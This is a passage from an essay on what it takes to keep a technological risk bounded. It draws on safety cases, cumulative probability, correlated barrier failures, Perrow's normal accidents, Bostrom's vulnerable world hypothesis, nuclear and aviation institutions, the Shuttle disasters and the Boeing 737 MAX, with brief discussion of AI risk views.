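- The engineers have found every credible way for gas to escape. They have studied the design and the records of leaks at other waterworks.
- The main valve leaks no more than once in 100 years. Several hundred valves of the same type have been in use for decades.
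- When gas does leak, a detector closes a second valve at least 99 times in 100. It has passed 300 tests out of 300.

Multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 gives 1 in 10,000, so the tank appears to meet the target. Because the argument is written down, a reviewer can look for its weakest step, and might ask whether the detector has its own power supply. If one leak in ten happens during a power cut that also disables the detector, gas will reach the houses about once in 900 years. The actual risk would then be eleven times the claimed risk, even if all the evidence in the list were accurate.

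A safety case fails if nobody reads it critically. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

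Leveson has argued that the method encourages this mistake, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Regulators can partly correct for this by paying someone independent to argue that the system is unsafe, and by requiring the operator to revise the case after every surprising failure. Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having, provided they were short and the people who ran the equipment could understand them. He recommended calling them "risk cases".

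## Testing whether the risk is bounded

A good safety case for the chlorine tank might show that gas will reach the houses no more than once in 10,000 years on average. The neighbours could believe that figure and still want to know how many of them a leak could kill, and whether the town plans to keep the tank for thirty years or three hundred, because a yearly probability doesn't measure the number of deaths or the total risk over the tank's lifetime.

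There is no standard definition of a bounded risk. Here, a risk is bounded if somebody can show and enforce limits on both its worst loss and its total probability over the whole period of use. Both limits are needed because one alone can be useless. A device with a one in a billion chance of killing everybody has a low total probability but no useful limit on the loss. If a factory press is certain to crush a worker's hand eventually, the worst loss is small but its probability has no useful limit.

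The risk from the chlorine tank is clearly bounded. The tank holds a fixed amount of gas, so engineers can work out how far a lethal cloud could drift and count the people who live within that distance. If the chance of such a release is 1 in 10,000 each year, it is about 0.5 per cent over 50 years. The town can also empty the tank as soon as it finds a safer disinfectant. In harder cases, whether the risk is bounded depends on how large the worst loss is, how small chances add up over time, whether the safeguards can fail together, how many people can cause the harm, and whether anyone could stop it.

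### The worst possible loss

A burst dam can kill many people, but the reservoir holds a limited amount of water, and that water runs downhill. Engineers can assume that the wall vanishes when the reservoir is full, calculate how deep the flood would be at each point in the valley, and map the area it would cover. If 20,000 people are in that area, the flood can drown at most 20,000, even if nobody receives a warning. A government that forbids new houses there adds an institutional limit to the physical one.

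Nobody can draw that line for a virus that passes between people. Suppose a laboratory worker catches one, and each infected person infects two others. The tenth round would produce about a thousand new cases, the twentieth about a million, and the thirty-third more than there are people on Earth. Real epidemics slow down much earlier, because people become immune or keep away from each other, and most viruses kill only a small share of those who catch them. The laboratory can therefore argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, but unlike the dam's engineers, it cannot argue that the harm cannot reach anyone beyond a certain point.

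Even a physical limit on a risk is reliable only if the physics behind it is right. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares this mistake with an earlier calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

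The designers' upper figure of 8 megatons came from their best model of what would happen. They could instead have calculated how much energy the bomb would release if all its fuel reacted. That ceiling would have been much higher, but it would not have depended on knowing how lithium behaves. The dam's engineers make the same kind of calculation when they assume that the whole wall disappears.

### A small chance repeated for centuries

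If a catastrophe has a yearly chance *p*, its total risk over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for the valve tests. A constant yearly chance of 0.1 per cent accumulates to 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

The cumulative risk stays low for ever only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to no more than 0.1 ÷ 0.02, or 5 per cent, however many years pass. The exact cumulative risk is slightly lower than this sum.

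| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Total for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% | 63% | certain |
| 0.1%, falling 2% a year | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1%, falling 2% a year for 50 years, then constant | 4.9% | 31% | certain |

The last row describes a government that works hard on safety for two generations and then loses interest. Hardly anyone would notice the difference during the first century, since the total is 4.9 per cent instead of 4.2. Over a thousand years, the total is about six times as high.

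Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who examined the arguments about the Large Hadron Collider, applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance by extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls for "existential security", a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". According to his figures, quoted in a summary of his argument, *What is existential security*, a constant risk of 1 per cent a century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, only 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, starting from the same 1 per cent, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore wants "a strict risk budget over our entire future".

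The risk doesn't need to decline steadily if it is tiny to begin with. The summary gives the example of a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. This is correct, but no argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Most owners only need to add up the risk over the period they plan to use a technology. A waterworks that will replace its tank in 50 years, for example, can add up 50 years of risk. There is no such end date for dangerous knowledge or for technologies that nobody plans to retire.

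### Why should the risk fall?

Ord gives some reasons to expect that later generations could keep reducing the risk. Institutions that watch for new dangers would lower it for many centuries, so people would not have to keep increasing their efforts. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts such arguments in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Ord puts the existential risk for this century at one in six. People give such high estimates because humanity has recently developed technologies that could destroy it. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

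Thorstad complains that nobody has explained in any detail how humanity would become wiser, as some hope, or how much this would help. He considers whether countries might learn to act together. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India or China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase falls far short of what is needed.

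Another hope is that wealth will bring safety. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, rich people gain little from consuming more and have much to lose, so they spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the pessimists mainly fear new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, because a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to send one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer the others to pay. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online post about Thorstad's argument, adds that the result depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast.

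Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Settlement might not protect against an engineered disease, which a spaceship could carry to Mars.

Thorstad finds these arguments inconclusive, but that does not show that the risk will stay high. He does not consider whether advanced AI might end the dangerous period, because he thinks the question is too large for one paper. He mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so surviving this one gains little. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent a century after two dangerous centuries, the same cut would be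 worth about 16 centuries. Anyone arguing that the cut is hugely valuable must therefore first show that the risk will fall.

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that people alive today may be able to influence the next few centuries but have little control over the millions of centuries after them. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century.

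Anyone who claims that an open-ended risk is bounded faces a serious problem, because a bound has to be enforceable and nobody alive today can enforce one in the year 5000. A government could more honestly claim that the total risk will stay below 3 per cent for the next 30 years, and that its successors will have to decide whether to continue. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that a society has to keep supplying safety as new dangers appear, because it can never solve the problem once and for all.

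The risks of ordinary technologies can fall fast enough for decades. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years, which works out at 7.5 per cent a year. Swedish road deaths fell by about 4 per cent a year between 1997 and 2019, then stopped falling. In both cases people learned from accidents that were common enough to study and small enough to survive. After the Comet crashes, for example, de Havilland strengthened the cabin. People could not learn this way from a catastrophe that left no one to investigate it.

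### Barriers that fail together

The power cut that disabled the chlorine tank's detector made the risk eleven times what the safety case claimed. A shared cause like that distorts the calculation more when the barriers are more reliable. If two barriers each fail independently one time in 1,000, both will fail together one time in a million.

If two barriers each fail 1 time in 1,000, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a technician who makes the same mistake twice, both will fail together about 1 time in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. All three would fail together one time in a billion if their failures were independent, but the shared cause would still disable them all 1 time in 10,000. The owner would do better to separate the two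 existing barriers. If that cut shared causes to a hundredth of each barrier's failures, both would fail together about 1 time in 90,000.

The joints in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in case one failed. On *Challenger*'s last flight, the failure of the first seal led the second to fail. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that the spare seal affected the decision to launch. Managers believed the Shuttle would survive a cold morning even if the first seal failed, so they were more willing to risk that failure by launching.

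### Accidents that more barriers cannot prevent

After studying the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no set of safeguards can prevent serious accidents forever. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene.

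In 1980 an oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine beneath the lake. The water drained into the mine, and a canal that normally flowed out of the lake reversed and formed a 150-foot waterfall. An underground gas well then ruptured and caught fire. The lake emptied in seven hours, though nobody died. *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia article on Perrow's theory, explains that the people in charge of each part did not understand how the parts were connected.

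Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. Extra safeguards could make things worse by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, for example, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

If an accident is certain to happen eventually, only the size of the loss can be bounded. Perrow drew much the same conclusion. Jason Collins writes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow wanted to ban nuclear weapons and nuclear power because the possible catastrophe was too large. For systems with enough benefits and smaller disasters, Perrow would have kept making improvements and accepted that some accidents would still happen.

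He also favoured dividing systems into modules, so that a failure in one part does not spread. Suppose a company replaces one chlorine tank that could kill 1,000 people with ten smaller ones in different places that could each kill 100. If every tank is as likely to leak as the original, the company can expect ten times as many leaks and the same number of deaths, but no single leak can kill more than 100 people. The tanks must be far enough apart that one flood or earthquake cannot break them all.

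Leveson and colleagues object that the accident record does not fit Perrow's theory. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airlines have very few accidents, and no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than 60 years. Mining and oil refining, which he rated lower, have many more accidents. He also classified whole industries, although engineers can choose how tightly to couple a particular design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make the theory circular.

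The airline record is strong evidence against him because there have been so many flights. The nuclear weapons record is much weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental explosion are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 1 in 20.

Perrow's later writing also weakens his case against reactors. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear accident within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he does not count either as a normal accident. A normal accident happens even though everyone tries hard to be safe, whereas the company that ran Fukushima had ignored warnings about tsunamis and evaded regulations. By his account, then, the two worst reactor accidents were preventable, and his main nuclear example is Three Mile Island. Preventable accidents are still a risk, though, because over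 many decades and hundreds of reactors, some company will probably ignore a warning again.

### Many people with the same power

Risk adds up across people as it does across years. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.5 per cent in one year and 63 per cent over ten years. With 10,000 laboratories it is 63 per cent in a single year, even though each director could truthfully say that his own laboratory was very unlikely to cause a disaster.

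Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would refuse to use one, but out of billions of people, some would set one off from hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen, and many cities would be destroyed. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make.

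Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its common problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

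Access to a technology matters more when each person could do more harm with it. Suppose it took five moderately skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If such a team could instead make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

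Keeping a technology in few hands does not always bound the risk, since those few may have strong reasons to use it. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war over a century would be about 59 per cent. Bostrom worries particularly about a weapon that would let whichever side struck first escape retaliation, because fear alone could then start a war. He also describes disasters that build up from many small actions, such as emitting greenhouse gases, and that no single person can cause or prevent.

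Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis seems hard to refute, because the danger need only appear "at some point", so another safe century would not disprove it. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, though only by spending a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks smaller groups could now do enormous damage with biology at much lower cost.

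He also uses fire to show that wide access need not mean unlimited harm. Almost anyone can buy matches, and nobody has tried to make matches that cannot start a fire. Instead, societies have made the surroundings safer with better materials, building codes and alarms. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The comparison is encouraging, but fire is an easier problem than disease because smoke makes it easy to detect and a gap between buildings can stop it.

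Nielsen fears that superintelligent AI would quickly find cheap and simple ways to cause a global catastrophe. He concedes that people with different backgrounds find this implausible and that a few examples rarely change their minds.

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, proposes a simpler scale based on who can use a technology without causing serious harm:

| Level | Who can use it safely | Examples |
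|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | The most dangerous pathogens and most destructive weapons |
| 2 | Trained professionals | Power plants, airliners |
| 3 | The general public, perhaps with a licence | Cars, prescription drugs |
| 4 | Anyone, even someone who means harm | Household goods, anything allowed on an aeroplane |

The scale can resolve some disputes in which people have different users in mind. One person calls AI safe because trained professionals can avoid the known pitfalls, and another calls it dangerous because a malicious user could do great harm. Crawford says both are right if AI is at level 2 or 3. He adds that a technology's level depends on the laws and culture around it. For example, an airliner belongs at level 2 only as long as someone keeps untrained people out of the cockpit.

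The levels cannot show whether a risk is bounded, because they leave out the size of the harm. A reckless driver may kill several people, while a reckless user of a virus-design tool might kill millions. Both technologies could belong at level 3. Crawford accepts that his scale is oversimplified and that accidents and deliberate misuse may need separate scales.

### Stopping in time

If gas leaks from a chlorine tank at a steady rate, twice as much escapes when a detector takes twenty minutes to close the valve as when it takes ten. Delay does much more harm in an epidemic. If cases double every four days and the authorities need four weeks to respond, the outbreak will be 128 times its original size when they act. If they need eight weeks, it will be more than 16,000 times its original size.

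Some harms stay hidden for so long that people go on causing them for decades. Suppose a building material exposes a million new people a year, and 1 per cent of them will die of a disease that takes 30 years to appear. By the time doctors see the first cases, 30 million people will have been exposed and 300,000 of them will die of the disease, even if the government bans the material that day. Asbestos caused harm in roughly this way. Nielsen observes that markets correct dangers well when customers suffer at once, as in an air crash, but badly when the harm comes late or falls on other people.

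An owner can also bound a risk by giving up the technology, if that removes the danger. For example, a town can protect the people in the valley below its dam by draining the reservoir. But nobody can withdraw a published method for making a virus more deadly. Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." A better defence may remove the danger later, but if no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as the knowledge survives.

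The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and have since dismantled most of them. They could build them again, and other states could learn how. The main physical obstacle is that plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, and this remains an obstacle only while somebody guards the stocks.

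## What a society must be able to do to keep a risk bounded

Most limits on a risk need continual upkeep. Nuclear stocks stay out of the wrong hands only while somebody guards them. A waterworks' chlorine tank meets its risk target only if staff keep testing the detector and the council keeps new houses away.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought nuclear power needed more of this upkeep than people were used to providing. In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972), he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy and in return asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions."

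Operators must keep cooling a large nuclear reactor after they shut it down. Weinberg gives the physical reason in *Nuclear Energy*, an essay he published a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The fuel stays radioactive after the chain reaction stops. A week after shutdown it may still give off 8,500 kilowatts of heat, and it will melt if nobody cools it.

The bargain also gets harder to keep as the industry grows, because risk adds up across reactors as it does across laboratories. In Weinberg's example, each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident each year, so 10,000 reactors would have one every two years on average. He doubted that the public would keep trusting such an industry, even if the accidents did little harm.

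Weinberg wanted to put reactors on a limited number of permanent, isolated sites, each run by an organisation that did nothing else. At the time, 27 of the 41 American companies with nuclear plants had only one reactor, and he thought these companies were less likely to build up enough experience. He also wanted better pay for operators. The superintendent of a nuclear plant earned about $40,000 a year, while the pilot of a transatlantic Boeing 747 earned about $100,000.

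Weinberg's opponents replied that people are fallible and no institution can change that. He pointed out that operators had caused or worsened the accidents at Browns Ferry, Alabama, in 1975 and at Three Mile Island, but had also contained them through ingenuity. Two successes are not much evidence that operators will contain every accident. A better answer is to choose a design that demands less of them, and Weinberg had long favoured a different type of reactor for that reason. The town can do the same by switching to the safer disinfectant.

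### Noticing small failures

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1976 by setting up a national reporting system. It asked NASA to run the system so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

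The total number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more honest. It is more worrying when people do dangerous work for a year and report nothing, or when they know of a fault but the information isn't passed on. The Boeing 737 MAX had an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors that measure the angle of the nose to the airflow disagreed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, published by the Democratic majority's staff in September 2020, Boeing employees at several levels knew this, and some had started the process of telling customers. Boeing never told the airlines, the pilots or the FAA, and kept delivering aircraft with the fault.

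Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. In October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off with a sensor that was off by 21 degrees, and crashed. A working alert could have shown the crew, and later the mechanics, which part might be faulty.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work with few accidents. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. Staff treated small mistakes as warnings, and in an emergency the person who knew most took charge, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something wrong.

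These habits seem sensible, but the researchers chose organisations that were already successful. To say how much the habits help, we would need to know how many organisations with the same habits had serious accidents. A carrier crew also practises constantly and can call off a training flight without losing much. A company that earns money only while its plant is running will find it much harder to let a junior employee shut the plant down.

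### Being able to stop

A second Boeing 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, and the American regulator did so on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months. It was expensive, but passengers could still travel because airlines had other aircraft.

Japan had a harder time replacing its reactors after the Fukushima accident. By May 2012 it had shut them all down, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell and colleagues (2019) estimated that people used less heating because of the higher prices, and that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. The figure depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. Even so, it suggests that a country that cannot manage without a technology may do serious harm by stopping it, and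 will be tempted to keep running it when it should not.

That temptation can influence a regulator too. In 2001 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, wanted the owners of certain reactors to inspect the reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. When workers examined the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely because it wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

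### Learning from a rival's mistakes

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators of similar plants. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators made the same mistake.

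American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months later. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting.

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could close all of them, so every company had reason to worry about the worst operator. Most also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, since they sold electricity in separate areas. Companies that compete for the same customers may be less open.

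The institute has limits even in nuclear power. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987 the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the company's board. This time the peer pressure worked, and the two most senior executives left in 1988.

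Emergency shutdowns at American reactors have fallen from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but regulation also became stricter and owners learned that a reliable plant makes more money.

### Remembering for as long as the danger lasts

If the chlorine tank leaks seriously once in 10,000 years, an engineer who works there for 30 years has a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing a serious leak. If she never sees one, her successors will have even less reason to believe it can happen. As a technology's safety record improves, its staff must learn more from accidents that happened elsewhere or before they were born.

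Dutch water boards have looked after dikes since the thirteenth century. They raise their own taxes, so they do not have to compete with schools or hospitals for money in years without floods. They are among the few institutions with anything like the longevity Weinberg wanted, but lasting for centuries did not ensure that they kept the dikes high enough. In 1953 a storm broke through the dikes in the south-west and drowned more than 1,800 people, although a government engineer had been warning for years that many of the dikes were too low.

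Experts can disappear much faster. In the 2000s the United States wanted to renew some old nuclear warheads still in its stockpile and needed a material code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it in the 1980s had retired or left.

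Weinberg was less worried about nuclear waste than many of his opponents because he calculated that after about 1,000 years it would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. He thought isolating it for that long was reasonable, and mentioned cave paintings that had survived for 12,000 years. But the paintings survived without anyone's help, so they support burying waste where nobody has to look after it. They are little evidence of whether people could look after anything for 1,000 years.

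### Prevention or recovery

A society can't prevent a cyclone, but it can reduce the number of people killed. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country later built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to pass on warnings, and a severe cyclone in 2007 killed about 3,400. But recovery plans can lack the preparation needed to carry them out. After the Fukushima accident, the authorities evacuated elderly hospital patients without enough medical care. The prefecture has since recorded more than 2,300 deaths linked to the evacuation and the hardships that followed the disaster.

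The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that governments rely too much on preventing particular dangers, a strategy he called anticipation. He preferred resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. Since nobody can predict most dangers, he thought money spent guarding against a specific one was often wasted, whereas wealth, medicine and general knowledge are useful in any emergency. He also thought people discover what is dangerous by trying new things on a small scale, which they cannot do if they must first prove those things safe.

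Suppose a country faces 100 possible disasters, all equally likely and equally deadly, and can afford to prevent ten of them. Preventing ten would save 10 per cent of the lives at risk. Spending the same money on hospitals that halved the deaths in any disaster would save 50 per cent. But if the country knew that ten of the disasters accounted for 80 per cent of the expected deaths, it should prevent those ten. Wildavsky accepted this and recommended prevention where a danger was likely and well understood.

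The example assumes that hospitals still work after every disaster. If one of the 100 disasters would kill everyone, prevention would be the only defence against it. Small trials do not help either if the first large failure cannot be reversed.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies, partly because the world might then have few other defences against a failure at one of them. They prefer to strengthen those defences, for example by improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

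This strategy takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have it. They argue that even when AI methods improve suddenly, organisations take decades to reorganise around them. American factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before their productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They think the need for safety slows adoption further in dangerous uses.

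One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples poorly fits their claim that hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt such models, but caution had not stopped hospitals from adopting this one, even though it did not work.

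More seriously, Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence mostly concerns how quickly ordinary organisations change. A criminal group does not need to retrain its staff or satisfy a regulator, and one fast adopter may be enough to cause a disaster. Developing a technology can also harm outsiders, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's risks to come from deployment. A virus that escapes from a laboratory does its damage before anyone has a product to deploy, and an AI system can cause harm while it is being tested.

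Resilience works worst against what Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls "recipes for ruin". These are simple, cheap procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a procedure counts as one depends on existing defences. A germ that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is immune. The order of inventions therefore matters, and Wildavsky's approach can work if the defence comes first. Some recipes may have no good defence, and then society could only try to prevent people from discovering them. Nielsen expects someone to discover recipes for ruin eventually, but he offers this as an opinion and does not argue for it in detail.

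A country that cannot tell which side is right should still build the hospitals and improve the filters, because they help either way. But it should not treat them as a reason to allow something it could not recover from.

### Whether the market will pay for safety

Nielsen thinks markets cope badly with delayed harm and harm to outsiders because companies do not always gain by paying for safety. Suppose a filter costs a factory £2 million and would prevent £3 million of expected harm, but only £0.5 million of that harm would fall on the factory and its customers. The owner would lose money by buying the filter, even though society would gain.

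The market can reward a company for making its product less safe even when the victims are customers, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's determination to avoid extra simulator training influenced the whole design. Engineers left out a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have required such training. Airlines bargained hard over training because they pay for it every year but may never have a crash.

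The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it saved, which gives other manufacturers a real incentive to avoid similar accidents. But that loss came after 346 people had died. The incentive also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Wildavsky defended markets by arguing that they make people richer and richer people live longer, so a costly rule can reduce safety overall. That may be true of some rules, but it doesn't show that the factory will buy the filter.

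Government is not always better at keeping a risk bounded. The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash but did not.

### How damage comes to seem normal

People can also lose the ability to recognise a warning, even while inspecting the evidence carefully. The rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to stay undamaged. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one. They studied the damage, concluded the seal still had plenty of margin, and recommended flying again. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the Shuttle returned safely.

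In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how managers came to treat an unexpected fault as an expected condition, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, they mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before.

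NASA argued that a seal could lose three times as much material as it had lost so far and still work, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to lose any. The damage showed that engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no good reason to think the damage would stay within that limit.

By January 1986, engineers had been able to examine the boosters from 23 Shuttle flights, and had found damage to the booster seals on seven of them. The safe return of those seven flights was very weak evidence that the damage was safe to accept. Even if such damage had destroyed the Shuttle one time in three, there would still have been about a 6 per cent chance that all seven flights would return safely.

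Freezing weather was forecast for *Challenger*'s last launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because cold stiffened the rubber seals. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's management overruled its engineers. The discussion focused on flights with seal damage, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The link became obvious when investigators included the undamaged flights. All four launches with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

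Seventeen years later NASA had accepted another kind of damage. Its original requirements said that no debris should hit the Shuttle, but insulating foam often broke off the fuel tank during launch. Investigators later found signs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had usable pictures. Managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the request. The Shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

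The Shuttle was so complicated that it had many faults on every flight. Most were harmless, and NASA could not have stopped for all of them, so the warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. Some critics also think that Vaughan is too kind to the managers, who had been told plainly not to launch. Both objections are reasons to write down in advance how much damage will stop the flights. Had NASA done so, its managers could not have adjusted the standard each time to fit what they had just found.

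### What the FAA calculated after the first 737 MAX crash

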